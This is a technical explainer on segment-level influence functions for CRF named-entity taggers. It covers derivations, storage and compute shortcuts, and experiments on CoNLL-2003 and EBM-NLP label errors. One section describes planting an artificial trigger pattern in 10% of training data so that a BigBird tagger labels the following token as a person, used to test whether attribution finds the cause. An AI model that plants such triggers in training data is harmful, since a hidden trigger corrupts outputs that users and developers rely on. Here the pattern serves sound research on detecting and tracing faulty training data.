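Exact segment influence is the result of a retraining test. We train again with the segment's conditional loss subtracted from the average loss $R$ over the $N$ training sentences:

$$\hat\theta_{-}=\arg\min_\theta\;R(\theta)-\frac1N\,CL(z^{[a,b]},\theta).$$

We then compare the old and new models on a segment $[c,d]$ of a test sentence $z'$:

$$\text{exact influence}=CL(z'^{[c,d]},\hat\theta_{-})-CL(z'^{[c,d]},\hat\theta).$$

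A positive result means that the model does worse on the test segment without the training segment's labels, so the training segment was supporting. The test loss is also conditional, measuring how well the model predicts the segment's correct labels given the correct labels for the rest of the sentence.

The choice of segment therefore matters when a name has several words. Suppose a tagger is given the correct labels for everything except "Manchester United". It assigns probability 0.80 to the location reading (B-LOC, I-LOC), 0.19 to the correct reading (B-ORG, I-ORG), and 0.01 to all other readings together. If both words form the test segment, the conditional loss is $-\ln 0.19=1.66$. If the test segment is only "United", the tagger is also given the correct label B-ORG for "Manchester". The probability of I-ORG is then at least $0.19/0.20=0.95$, and the loss is at most 0.05.

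The tagger's mistake adds little to the loss when we look at one word of the name at a time. The same can happen in the training data. If an annotator has labelled both words of a club's name as a location, each wrong label makes the other easy to predict, so both have small conditional losses. Deleting one of them may change little, even if deleting both would change a lot. Jain and colleagues define segment influence for segments of any length, but in practice they limit training segments to single tokens to save computation.

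### Replacing retraining with a derivative

Retraining once per segment would be even slower than retraining once per sentence. Jain and colleagues replace it with the same device that gives whole-example influence, except that the small extra weight $\epsilon$ goes on the conditional loss of the segment:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;R(\theta)+\epsilon\,CL(z^{[a,b]},\theta).$$

The rest of the derivation is the same as for whole examples. The parameters shift by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla CL(z^{[a,b]},\hat\theta)$, which changes the conditional loss of the test segment at the rate

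$$I(z^{[a,b]},z'^{[c,d]})=-\nabla CL(z'^{[c,d]},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla CL(z^{[a,b]},\hat\theta).$$

This is the formula for whole-example influence with a conditional loss in place of each joint loss. The Hessian $H$ is still computed on the fully labelled training set, so it is the same for every segment. If both segments cover their whole sentences, there are no other labels to condition on, and the formula reduces to whole-example influence. The formula also covers mixed cases, such as the effect of a whole training sentence on one name in a test sentence.

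As with whole examples, removing a segment corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, so the estimated change in the test loss is $-I/N$. Because of the minus sign, a supporting segment has a positive exact influence but a negative $I$.

### Why the conditional probability is cheap in a CRF

In many models, the probability of some labels given all the others would require a sum over a huge number of possible outputs. A linear-chain CRF avoids most of this work, because its score for a labelling is a sum of local terms. Jain and colleagues sort these terms into three groups:

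- $s_{\text{out}}$ holds the token scores and pair scores that involve only labels outside the segment.
- $s_{\text{in}}$ holds those that involve only labels inside it.
- $s_{\text{border}}$ holds the two pair scores that link the segment to the label before it and the label after it.

The conditional probability is the exponentiated score of the actual labelling, divided by the sum of exponentiated scores over all fillings of the segment. Every filling has the same $s_{\text{out}}$, so that factor cancels:

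$$p(y_{[a,b]}\mid y_{-[a,b]},x)=\frac{e^{s_{\text{in}}(y)+s_{\text{border}}(y)}}{\sum_{y'_{[a,b]}}e^{s_{\text{in}}(y')+s_{\text{border}}(y')}}.$$

The CRF's overall normalising sum cancels as well. For a three-word name in a sentence of 40 words, the denominator has 729 terms instead of $9^{40}$, and the usual token-by-token algorithm computes their sum without listing them. The only labels outside the segment that matter are those of its two immediate neighbours, though every word outside it can matter because the neural network $F$ reads the whole sentence before it produces a vector for each token.

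The marginal loss takes more computation because it covers the rest of the sentence. Tsuboi and colleagues run the token-by-token algorithm twice, once over all labellings and once over only those that agree with the known labels. Each run gives a sum, and the marginal loss is the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. The approximate formula contains only conditional losses, so it doesn't require the marginal loss.

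### The gradient for a single token

When the segment is a single token $t$, we can write out the gradient in full. Let $F_t$ be short for $F(x)_t$, the vector that the neural network produces for the token. A candidate label $c$ has a total score made up of its token score and its pair scores with the two neighbouring labels:

$$u_c=T_{y_{t-1},c}+(WF_t)_c+T_{c,y_{t+1}},\qquad q_c=\frac{e^{u_c}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}.$$

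Here $q_c$ is the conditional probability of label $c$. The conditional loss of the actual label is $-u_{y_t}+\log\sum_k e^{u_k}$, and its derivative with respect to $u_c$ is $q_c$ for every wrong label and $q_c-1$ for the actual one. Collect these derivatives, with their signs reversed, in an error vector:

$$e_t=\mathbf 1_{y_t}-q,$$

where $\mathbf 1_{y_t}$ has a one at the actual label and zeros elsewhere. Since $W$ enters $u_c$ only through the product of its row $c$ with $F_t$, the chain rule gives

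$$\nabla_W CL=-\,e_t\,F_t^\top,\qquad \nabla_T CL=-\big(\mathbf 1_{y_{t-1}}e_t^\top+e_t\,\mathbf 1_{y_{t+1}}^\top\big).$$

The gradient for the token scores is an error vector times a feature vector. The error vector measures how far the model's probabilities are from the label, and the feature vector describes the token in its context. The gradient for the pair scores combines the same error vector with the neighbouring labels.

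In the two-token example, the second token has a conditional probability of 0.714 for LOC, so its error vector has 0.286 at LOC and −0.286 at O. The joint loss gives a larger error at the same token, 0.4, because it uses a probability of 0.6 for LOC, which is not conditioned on the first label. The extra 0.114 comes from the first token's label. In this model, LOC at one token makes LOC more likely at the next, so training on the first label also raises the second token's score for LOC. Deleting the second label removes 0.286 of the 0.4 and leaves the 0.114 that comes from the first label.

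The product form also explains which training labels support a prediction and which oppose it. Leave out the Hessian and the pair scores for a moment. The gradient dot product of a training token and a test token is then $(e\cdot e')(F\cdot F')$, and a positive value means support. Suppose the test token is a one-word club name whose correct label is B-ORG, and the model gives probabilities of 0.2 to B-ORG and 0.8 to B-LOC. Its error vector has 0.8 at B-ORG and −0.8 at B-LOC. For training tokens in similar contexts, where $F\cdot F'$ is positive and these are also the only two plausible labels, the first factor is as follows:

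| Training label | Probability of that label | $e\cdot e'$ | Effect on the test label |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-ORG | 0.70 | +0.48 | supporting |
| B-LOC | 0.70 | −0.48 | opposing |
| B-LOC | 0.99 | −0.016 | barely opposing |

A wrong label gets a large opposing score when the context is similar and the model has not fully learned the label. The score shrinks towards zero once the model predicts the wrong label with near certainty.

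### Theoretical limits

The first limit concerns the retraining test that defines exact influence. If the features are fixed, the ordinary CRF loss is convex, so every local minimum is global, but deleting labels can make the loss nonconvex. The ordinary loss is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex, minus a score that is linear in the parameters. The marginal loss subtracts a second log-sum instead of the linear score, and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Tsuboi and colleagues point this out for training on partial labels, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own definition.

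The retrained model may therefore depend on where training starts, in which case a segment has more than one "exact" influence. Tsuboi and colleagues started from the parameters they had learned on complete labels. That would be sensible here too, because it keeps the new model close to the old one. For a linear tagger, the problem is probably minor when only one segment is missing, because the gap affects one sentence out of $N$ and a penalty on large parameters can add enough curvature to keep the whole objective convex. When the network below the CRF is also trained, the loss is not convex even with complete labels.

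The method also requires a model that is trained on log probabilities and lets us compute the probability of any segment given the rest, along with its gradient. The definition of exact influence does not depend on a chain, and Jain and colleagues note that the same derivation works for other structured outputs. Structured support vector machines may not fit, because they learn scores without probabilities. Word alignment, which matches the words of a sentence with those of its translation, is difficult because summing over all labellings is too slow, as Tsuboi and colleagues note. Generated text poses a similar problem, since replacing one token changes the probabilities of all later ones.

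A tagger without a CRF predicts each label independently, so it meets both requirements. The conditional loss of a token is its own term in the training loss, and the token influences add up to the influence of the whole example.

### Other ways to change part of an example

Researchers have also altered training examples by replacing labels, hiding words or dropping points from a sequence. These changes answer different questions, as the sentence about Leeds shows:

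| Change | Words | Labels | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a label | Leeds beat Arsenal | ? O B-ORG | What if nobody had labelled "Leeds"? |
| Replace a label | Leeds beat Arsenal | B-ORG O B-ORG | What if the annotator had labelled it correctly? |
| Hide a word | ____ beat Arsenal | B-LOC O B-ORG | How much of the sentence's influence depends on the word "Leeds"? |
| Remove the sentence | none | none | What if the sentence had not been in the data? |

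**Replacing labels.** Koh and Liang derive the effect of replacing an example with an altered version by moving a little weight from the original to the altered one. The effect is the difference between the two versions' influences, and the derivation applies to discrete changes such as a new word or label.

In a CRF, replacing a segment's labels changes only the conditional loss, because the marginal loss does not involve them. For a single token, the probabilities $q$ cancel when we subtract one error vector from the other, which leaves 1 at the new label and −1 at the old one. The training token in the last row of the previous table has the wrong label B-LOC, to which the model assigns a probability of 0.99. Changing this label to B-ORG changes $e\cdot e'$ by 1.6, while deleting it changes $e\cdot e'$ by only 0.016.

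The estimated benefit of correcting the label is thus a hundred times that of deleting it. This difference could easily matter for systematic errors. If hundreds of sentences contain the same mistake, the model will predict it with confidence, and deleting any one of the wrong labels will seem to help very little. Someone who intends to correct labels should therefore estimate the effect of replacing them as well as removing them.

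Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, use replacement to edit a model rather than explain it. For example, to make a model no longer reflect a credit card number that appeared in its training emails, they swap the number for random digits and shift the parameters by the estimated effect of the swap. Each token in a language model's training text is both a target to predict and context for later tokens, so they replace the number in both roles. They prove guarantees for strongly convex losses but have only experimental evidence for deep networks.

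**Reweighting points within a sequence.** Cross-validation estimates how well a model predicts unseen data by repeatedly leaving out some data and retraining. *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models* (Ghosh, Stephenson and colleagues, 2020) approximates the retraining with a derivative. It uses two weighting schemes for models that relate observations to hidden states. Scheme A drops an observation but keeps its hidden state, which suits a missing reading in the middle of a time series. Scheme B drops both, which suits points beyond the end of the series. The schemes are equivalent when the missing points are at the end of a chain but generally differ elsewhere.

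Segment influence multiplies a separate conditional loss by its weight, so the objective changes in proportion to the weight. Schemes A and B instead put the weight inside the sum over hidden states, where its effect on the loss is not proportional. Ghosh and colleagues still found close agreement with retraining for scheme A on traffic counts from a Los Angeles freeway and for scheme B on crime counts from 384 districts of Philadelphia.

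They also derive a third scheme, which drops labels inside a CRF by summing over their possible values. This scheme is the closest of the three to segment influence, but they did not test it. Their named entity experiment left out each of 500 sentences in turn and adjusted only the 99 parameters of the CRF layer. The estimates matched retraining well, even when that layer was far from fully trained. This is good evidence for whole-example influence in the last layer of a tagger, but the experiment did not remove individual labels.

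**Hiding words.** Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, hide a span of the training text behind mask symbols and leave the label alone. Let $\tilde z$ be the masked training example and $\tilde z'$ a test example with a masked span. They define two scores:

$$\text{IF}^{+}=\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z)-\nabla L(\tilde z)\big),$$

$$\text{IF}^{++}=\big(\nabla L(\tilde z')-\nabla L(z')\big)^\top H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z)-\nabla L(\tilde z)\big).$$

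IF+ estimates how the test loss would change if the masked text replaced the original in training, so a positive score means the training span supports the test label. IF++ measures a test span's importance by how much masking it raises the loss, and estimates how the training span affects that importance. The subtraction resembles the one in segment influence, where the conditional loss is the joint loss minus the loss with some labels missing. But Zhang and colleagues mask text in the input, and their examples have one label each.

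Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on sentiment towards particular aspects of restaurants and neighbourhoods, such as the service or the food. On the restaurant reviews, the share of the ten highest-ranked training examples with the same label as the test item was 22% with ordinary influence, 26% with IF+ and 65% with IF++. On the neighbourhood reviews, it was 53%, 42% and 62%. Matching labels do not show that the model relied on those examples, though they make an explanation look sensible. When the researchers removed the top-ranked fifth of the restaurant data and retrained, accuracy fell by 9.8 points for ordinary influence and by only 3.6 for IF++. They consider the retraining results inconclusive. The test also removed whole reviews, so it could not isolate the effect of a span.

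Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, look for the words that make a training example influential. One version of their method takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training words and highlights the words to which the score is most sensitive. They tested several versions on film reviews that contain a rating such as "8/10", which lets a model guess the sentiment without using the rest of the review. For each test review, they checked whether a rating was among the top five words. Influence combined with gradients found one in 98% of cases, compared with 78% for the better of two methods that highlight words in the test review itself. A version without influence functions did just as well (99%) by retrieving similar training reviews and looking for words that distinguished them from dissimilar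 ones.

In a small user study, nine graduate students tried to identify misleading words that the researchers had planted in the training data. The students found 47% of these words with highlighted training examples, 32% with highlighted test words and 4% with unhighlighted training examples. So highlighting can help people spot a pattern, at least in classification. For a tagger, though, highlighting shows which words affect a sentence's total influence on a prediction, and these may not include the word with the wrong label.

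The distinction between words and labels is less clear in language models because the text to predict is also the context. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) deletes one sentence from a training example and measures how the example's influence changes. This removes the sentence both as a target and as context. Grosse and colleagues separate a token's influence in these two roles.

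## What segment influence costs and the shortcuts that make it affordable

Computing segment influence requires a gradient for the test segment, a gradient for every training segment, and the inverse Hessian. For a modern tagger, neither the inverse Hessian nor the full set of training gradients fits on an ordinary computer.

### Counting parameters and segments

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Jain and colleagues built their tagger on BigBird, a neural network with 123 million parameters. Its Hessian would fill about 61 petabytes at four bytes per entry, and inverting it would take roughly $2\times10^{24}$ operations.

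The Hessian has to be inverted only once, because all segments share it. Ghosh and colleagues rely on the same fact in their approximation to cross-validation. For a model with $D$ parameters, their method takes on the order of $D^3$ operations for the inversion and then about $D^2$ for each item left out.

Each training gradient has $p$ entries, so storing the gradients of $N$ examples takes $Np$ numbers. The alternative is to recompute them all for each new test item. Working with segments multiplies the storage or computation by a factor that grows roughly with the square of the sentence length, since a sentence of $T$ tokens contains $T(T+1)/2$ unbroken segments, or 105 for a sentence of 14 tokens.

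The table applies these counts to the English CoNLL-2003 training set. The last column covers only the matrix $W$, which maps each token's 768 features to scores for nine labels and so has 6,912 entries.

| What to store | How many | All 123 million parameters | $W$ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 1 | 61 PB | 0.19 GB |
| Gradients of sentences | 14,987 | 7.4 TB | 0.41 GB |
| Gradients of single tokens | 203,621 | 100 TB | 5.6 GB |
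| Gradients of all segments | at least 1.49 million | at least 730 TB | at least 41 GB |

The last row assumes that every sentence has the average length of 13.6 tokens. The actual total is higher because sentence lengths vary and the number of segments grows faster than sentence length.

### Checking the published storage figures

Jain and colleagues report that gradients for $W$ take 27 KB each, about 9 GB for all single tokens in the corpus and about 240 GB for all segments. The first figure is right, since 6,912 four-byte numbers take 27,648 bytes, but the totals are harder to reproduce.

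Nine gigabytes would hold about 326,000 gradients, which is 60% more than the 203,621 training tokens that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder report. Adding the development and test sets gives 301,418 tokens and 8.3 GB, which is closer, but the method needs to store gradients only for training data. Splitting rare words into pieces could also explain the difference if the network produced an average of 1.6 pieces per word, but Jain and colleagues average the pieces of each word before the CRF layer, so each word needs only one gradient.

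The larger total implies 8.7 million segments, or 579 per training sentence, about the number in a 34-word sentence. If the examples are whole articles instead, they average 215 tokens and the gradients need at least 609 GB. Neither way of counting gives 240 GB. Despite this mismatch, storing a gradient for every token is manageable for this small corpus, while storing one for every segment soon becomes impractical.

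### The three shortcuts

One shortcut is to **use only the last layer**. Jain and colleagues take gradients only for $W$ and for $T$, the matrix of scores for adjacent labels. Together these have 6,993 parameters, about 17,600 times fewer than the whole model. They treat the network $F$, which produces the features, as fixed. But training changed $F$ too, so the score omits any effect a training label had on how the network represents words.

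**Leaving out the Hessian** saves less than it seems to when only the last layer is used. A Hessian for 6,993 parameters takes about 0.2 GB, and a desktop computer can invert it after damping. The damping is needed because adding the same vector to every row of $W$ changes every label's score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss has flat directions and the undamped Hessian has no inverse. Leaving out the Hessian avoids having to choose a damping constant.

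**Scoring single tokens** instead of every segment reduces the number of gradients needed for a 14-token sentence from 105 to 14, but it may miss a name whose words are all mislabelled.

We can also reduce storage without approximation. For a single token, the gradient for $W$ is an error vector times a feature vector, so we can store the two vectors and multiply them when needed. That takes $768+9=777$ numbers instead of 6,912 and reduces the storage for the training tokens from 5.6 GB to 0.63 GB. The gradient for $T$ requires only the same error vector and the two neighbouring labels.

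The same idea extends to longer segments. A segment's gradient for $W$ is a sum of such products, one per token, and all segments that contain a token share its feature vector. A 14-token sentence needs 14 feature vectors and 560 error vectors, or 15,792 numbers in total, while storing a full gradient for each of its 105 segments would take 725,760. Storage alone is therefore not a good reason to limit the method to single tokens, although the number of scores to compute still grows with the number of segments.

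### What remains of the score

With all three shortcuts, the part of the score that comes from $W$ is the single-token dot product derived earlier, with a minus sign:

$$I=-\sum_{c}\sum_{j}(e_cF_j)(e'_cF'_j)=-(e\cdot e')(F\cdot F').$$

Here $e$ and $F$ are the error and feature vectors of the training token, and $e'$ and $F'$ are those of the test token.

Suppose the labels are O, LOC and ORG, and the test token is a club name. The model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the correct label is ORG. The error vector is therefore $(-0.1,-0.7,0.8)$. The table compares it with four training tokens, using made-up feature similarities:

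| Training token | Error vector | $e\cdot e'$ | $F\cdot F'$ | Score $I$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOC, similar context | (−0.1, 0.4, −0.3) | −0.51 | 10 | +5.1 | opposing |
| ORG, similar context | (−0.1, −0.3, 0.4) | 0.54 | 10 | −5.4 | supporting |
| LOC, different context | (−0.1, 0.4, −0.3) | −0.51 | 1 | +0.51 | weakly opposing |
| O, similar context, model confident | (0.02, −0.01, −0.01) | −0.003 | 10 | +0.03 | almost none |

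For the LOC token in the first row, the products are 0.01, −0.28 and −0.24, which sum to −0.51. Training on this label raises the score of LOC and lowers that of ORG for words with similar features, the opposite of the change that would improve the prediction for the test token.

The pair scores in $T$ add a smaller term. If a training token has neighbouring labels $a$ and $b$, and the test token has $a'$ and $b'$, the term is

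$$-\big[(e\cdot e')(\mathbf 1_{a=a'}+\mathbf 1_{b=b'})+e_{b'}e'_a+e_{a'}e'_b\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is one if the two labels match and zero otherwise. If both tokens have O on either side, the training token in the first row gains another 1.00, for a total of 6.1.

Comparing a test token with all 203,621 training tokens now takes about 160 million multiplications for $W$, which run in a fraction of a second. The method closely resembles a nearest-neighbour search, which would rank training tokens by $F\cdot F'$ alone, but the error term adds a sign that distinguishes supporting from opposing labels.

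### Do the shortcuts change the ranking?

Jain and colleagues justify the first two shortcuts with results from classification. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) adapted BERT to sentiment and natural language inference, then ranked 500 training examples for each of 100 test examples. Rankings computed with the Hessian correlated highly with rankings computed without it, and rankings based on gradients from only the last layer correlated highly with those based on BERT's top five layers.

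For one test sentence, computing influence over the top five layers took about five minutes on a graphics card from 2015, while computing it over the last layer took less than a hundredth of a second. The five-layer version would need about six days for all 1,821 test sentences in the sentiment data.

They also removed the 500 highest-ranked training examples for each of 50 test examples and retrained, using only the last layer for the gradient scores. These were the average changes in the probability of the original prediction:

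| Ranking method | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Influence with Hessian | −0.526 | −0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.516 | −0.446 |
| Nearest neighbours by distance | −0.540 | −0.266 |
| Random removal | −0.021 | −0.029 |

Leaving out the Hessian made little difference on the sentiment task, and on the inference task the simpler score had a slightly larger effect. This reasonably supports using that shortcut in the last layer of a classifier.

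The correlations over five layers are weaker evidence because of how Pezeshkpour and colleagues approximated the inverse Hessian. They used LiSSA, an iterative method that starts with the gradient $v$ and repeats the step $x\leftarrow v+(I-H/s)x$. It converges to $sH^{-1}v$, and the scaling factor $s$ keeps it from diverging. With a large $s$ and too few steps, however, the result is nearly a multiple of $v$, as if the Hessian had been ignored. For example, if two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.1, the inverse Hessian should weight them in a ratio of one to ten, but after 100 steps with $s=1000$ the weights differ by only 5%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report using a large scaling factor, so some of the agreement may come from the approximation.

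A few training examples with very large gradients can also dominate the dot products, with or without the Hessian. In a test that used sentiment training sentences as test items, each sentence should have ranked itself first, but only 0.01% did with either method because the same few examples topped every list. Scaling the gradients to length 1 raised the success rate without the Hessian to 95.9%. The factorised score for taggers has the same weakness, since a token with a large error and a long feature vector can rank highly for many test tokens.

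The comparison also doesn't show whether the last layer agrees with the rest of the network, because the top five layers are all late ones. Yeh, Taly and colleagues argue in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) that it often does not, because of a cancellation effect. If most training examples push on the same parameter in opposite directions, the parameter barely moves and has little effect on what the model learns, but each example still gets a large influence score through it.

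Yeh and colleagues observed this cancellation in a small network that sorts news stories by topic. Its 102 bias parameters, constants added to each layer's outputs, had a slightly larger total gradient than the other 21,120 parameters outside the word embeddings, but moved only about a sixth as far during training. Later layers also had more cancellation than early ones, which they attribute to features that many examples share.

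Their alternative is to apply TracIn to the word embeddings, the network's first layer, which holds one vector per vocabulary item. The gradient is zero for any word not in the text, so the score is a sum over words that the training and test texts share. These include start and end markers, so texts with no real words in common can still influence each other. The gradients pass back through all the later layers, so the score for a shared word also depends on its context. For example, the gradient similarity for "not" was 0.34 between two sentences that used it as a plain negation, but −0.05 when one of them used "not only".

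In retraining tests with BERT, removing the examples that this method ranked highest had much more effect on the probability of the correct label:

| Task | Supporting removed, last layer | Supporting removed, embeddings | Opposing removed, last layer | Opposing removed, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.013 | −0.100 | +0.023 | +0.149 |
| News topics | −0.021 | −0.166 | +0.028 | +0.130 |
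| Inference | +0.006 | −0.198 | +0.026 | +0.169 |

The figures are averages over removals of 10 to 100 examples for the first two tasks and up to 5,000 for the inference task. For inference, the method used only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text. Restoring the Hessian did not improve the last layer's results. On toxic comments, the changes were −0.008 and +0.014, slightly smaller than without it. In these tests, the choice of layer therefore mattered far more than the Hessian.

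Yeh and colleagues limit their finding to models in which all layers learn to produce a single classification, so it does not automatically apply to taggers. Using word embeddings in a tagger would also take much more storage. The loss on a single label depends on every word in the sentence, so a sentence of 14 different words would need $14\times14\times768=150{,}528$ numbers for its single-token gradients, compared with 10,878 in the factorised form.

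Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute the explanation in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They added wrong labels to eight language-understanding data sets, removed the 30% of examples with the worst influence scores and retrained, using ten random seeds per setting. In three models for which they report the comparison, a layer's cancellation had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining (between −0.3 and 0.3). The best layers were usually early or middle attention layers, which combine information from different words, though the smallest model did best with later ones. For Llama-3.2 1B, no influence method beat removing examples at random.

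They did agree that the last layer performed poorly when they averaged scores over test examples. But it did much better when they instead counted votes from each test example against its lowest-ranked training examples. For Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, TracIn on the last layer rose from twelfth place to first. This suggests that the last layer holds useful information that a few very large scores can obscure. Voting works for cleaning an entire data set, where there are many test examples, but it helps less with explaining one mislabelled club name.

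### Keeping the Hessian without storing it

The evidence that the Hessian matters is better for models with many layers. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced the use of words such as "anymore", sentences with that construction scored higher on average than other sentences under the two methods that approximate the Hessian, but not under the method that omits it.

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, approximate the Hessian with a procedure called Arnoldi iteration. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without writing out the matrix, so they start from a random vector $v$ and compute $Hv$, $H^2v$ and so on, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Within the small space that these vectors span, they find the directions $g_1,\dots,g_k$ in which the loss curves most strongly, with curvatures $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$. In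 the sign convention used here, the influence is then approximately

$$I(z,z')\approx-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\big(g_i\cdot\nabla L(z)\big)\big(g_i\cdot\nabla L(z')\big)}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each example needs only $k$ numbers, and Schioppa and colleagues mostly used between 10 and 100. Finding the directions took 139 minutes for a translation model on a 16-core accelerator and 15 hours for a 300-million-parameter image model on a smaller accelerator. They then scored 2.2 million translation examples per hour. They report that their method is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than LiSSA and about ten times faster than TracIn.

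Arnoldi iteration discards the directions with low curvature, which are the ones the inverse Hessian weights most. Schioppa and colleagues defend this by arguing that training moves the parameters mainly along directions of high curvature, and that dividing by a noisy estimate of a small curvature causes a large error. In a test on a small image network, their approximation found mislabelled examples better than the exact Hessian did, which fits their argument.

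Whether Arnoldi iteration beats random directions depends on the task. For finding mislabelled digits with a larger image network, Arnoldi iteration with 100 directions had an average precision of 92.9, slightly below the 93.9 for random directions without a Hessian. TracIn with ten checkpoints reached 98.7 but took about twenty times as long. For finding mismatched sentence pairs in translation, Arnoldi iteration scored 47.8 and random directions 31.3, both with ten directions. The accuracy of Arnoldi iteration fell sharply when Schioppa and colleagues used only the last three decoder layers.

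Jain and colleagues suggest compression as a way to scale up segment influence. One option would be to project each segment's gradient onto a few directions. With 20 directions, storing the projections for the 1.49 million segments in the first table would take about 0.12 GB, even though the gradients would cover the whole network. A single forward computation can also measure how all the segment losses in a sentence change along one direction, so the number of passes would depend on the number of directions, not segments. These are only estimates of memory and computation, and a retraining test would be needed to show whether so few directions can distinguish one token's label from the next.

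Current software includes several of these components. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source library of that name and compares it with two others, Kronfluence and dattri. All three can compress gradients, and Bergson and Kronfluence can also compute per-token scores and spread the work over several machines. Bergson can save gradients to disk and build a search index over them. A CRF's loss is not a sum over tokens, so users who want segment influence for a CRF tagger still have to supply the conditional loss.

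## Tests of segment influence on named entity recognition

Jain and colleagues tested segment influence in five experiments. The first compares the formula with retraining, and the others check whether the scores help locate faulty training labels. Four of the five experiments use the CoNLL-2003 news corpus. The fifth uses EBM-NLP, a collection of clinical trial abstracts in which the "entities" are phrases describing the patients, the treatments (called interventions) and the outcomes. Crowd workers labelled its 4,794 training and validation abstracts, and medical professionals labelled the 191 test abstracts.

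Every experiment after the first uses BigBird with a CRF layer as the tagger and computes influence scores with all three shortcuts: last-layer gradients, no Hessian and single training tokens. The tagger reaches an F1 score of 92% on the CoNLL test set and 73.3% on EBM-NLP. F1 combines the share of predicted entities that are correct with the share of true entities that the tagger finds.

### Agreement with retraining

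Training BigBird on CoNLL takes 45 minutes on a graphics card, so 400 retraining tests would take more than twelve days. Jain and colleagues used a small linear tagger instead. Its features are a fixed vector for each word, the part of speech, and indicators such as digits and capital letters, including those of the neighbouring words. They trained it on 1,000 examples until no entry of the gradient exceeded $10^{-6}$, which put the parameters very close to a minimum.

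They then picked 20 validation tokens that the tagger had mislabeled. For each one, they took the 20 training tokens with the largest estimated influence in either direction, 400 in total. They removed these labels one at a time, retraining after each removal, and measured the change in the conditional loss of all 20 validation tokens. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89. They think the remaining deviations probably come from numerical instability in inverting the Hessian.

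The estimates account for about 79% of the variance in the actual changes. This is a good result, but the test's design probably raised the figure. Each training token had an extreme score for at least one validation token and may have had almost no effect on most of the others, and such a wide spread tends to raise a correlation. A rank correlation for each validation token would be more informative for someone who reads only the top of a ranking.

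The experiment also tests a different formula from the one in the other four. This formula includes the Hessian, and the linear tagger has no deeper layers for the gradient to leave out. BigBird, by contrast, trained for up to 15 epochs (passes through the data), and Jain and colleagues kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which may not be at a minimum of the training loss. The 0.89 is therefore good evidence for the derivation but weak evidence for the scores on BigBird. Those scores need a separate test of whether they find faults whose location is already known.

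### A planted pattern

In the second experiment, Jain and colleagues inserted an artificial pattern into a random 10% of the CoNLL training examples, so that the tagger would learn to label the token after it as a person (PER). They also inserted the pattern into 10% of the validation examples, where the tagger predicted PER for every token that followed it. A good attribution method should trace these predictions to the training tokens next to the pattern.

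Segment influence ranked an affected token first in every case, while whole-example influence ranked an affected training example first only 26.3% of the time. A random choice would succeed about 10% of the time, so the whole-example score contains some information about the cause, but it would mislead most people who relied on it.

A simpler method, segment nearest neighbour, also found the affected examples. It uses no gradients and searches the training data for the token whose feature vector is most similar to the test token's. Jain and colleagues include it wherever it applies.

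The comparison with whole-example influence changes both the unit of training data and the part of the test example being explained. Scoring whole training examples by their effect on a single test token would show how much of the improvement comes from explaining a smaller part of the test example, but the experiment does not include this test.

### Real errors in the news corpus

Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, found 1,320 incorrect labels among the corpus's 35,089. In nearly half of these, the annotators marked the right words but chose the wrong type. For example, they labelled the city of Antwerp as an organisation in a sentence about heroin smuggling. Other errors include missed names, wrong boundaries and sentence breaks in the middle of a name.

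Jain and colleagues used this list as the ground truth for their third experiment. They took ten validation examples with corrected labels and looked for training labels that made the model less likely to predict the correct ones. They scored each training token by averaging its ten highest influences on the validation tokens, because averaging over all of them would have diluted the signal. Each document's score was the mean or maximum of its token scores. They compared this approach with methods that need no corrected examples, such as ranking documents by average token loss.

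Influence scores found the faulty documents quickly, but so did average token loss. Computing the loss takes only one pass of the tagger through the training data, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer influence scores.

The list of errors used as the answer key may favour loss, however. Reiss and colleagues trained groups of taggers and reviewed the labels that most of them disagreed with. If all the taggers had learned to reproduce an error, they would not have flagged it, so it would be less likely to appear on the list. The reviewers did find 470 of the errors by reading the text around flagged labels, which reduces this bias. In addition, about a quarter of the errors in the training data involve wrong sentence breaks, which segment influence does not target.

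### Random and systematic errors

Jain and colleagues suspected that the overall result hid a difference between types of error. Loss might be good at finding careless slips, and influence better at finding errors that follow a pattern. To test this, they added errors of both kinds to the corrected corpus.

For the systematic errors, they chose 20 of the 105 training documents that begin with the word "SOCCER". If a token in these documents was labelled as an organisation and matched a place name in Wikidata, a public database, they changed its label to LOC. For the random errors, they chose 100 other documents and gave every entity a random label. The influence methods again used ten validation documents, this time all about soccer.

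On the random errors, the simple baselines did slightly better than influence. On the soccer errors, the influence methods did much better than the baselines, but whole-example influence was almost as good as segment influence.

A tagger can learn a systematic error as if it were a rule, after which the wrong labels no longer have a high loss. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, found evidence of this in part of the CoNLL corpus. They trained taggers on the original labels, on corrected labels, and on corrected labels with simulated errors, then tested all of them on corrected labels:

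| Training labels | Share of labels with errors (%) | F1 on corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0 | 94.0 |
| Original, with the annotators' own errors | 5.5 | 89.8 |
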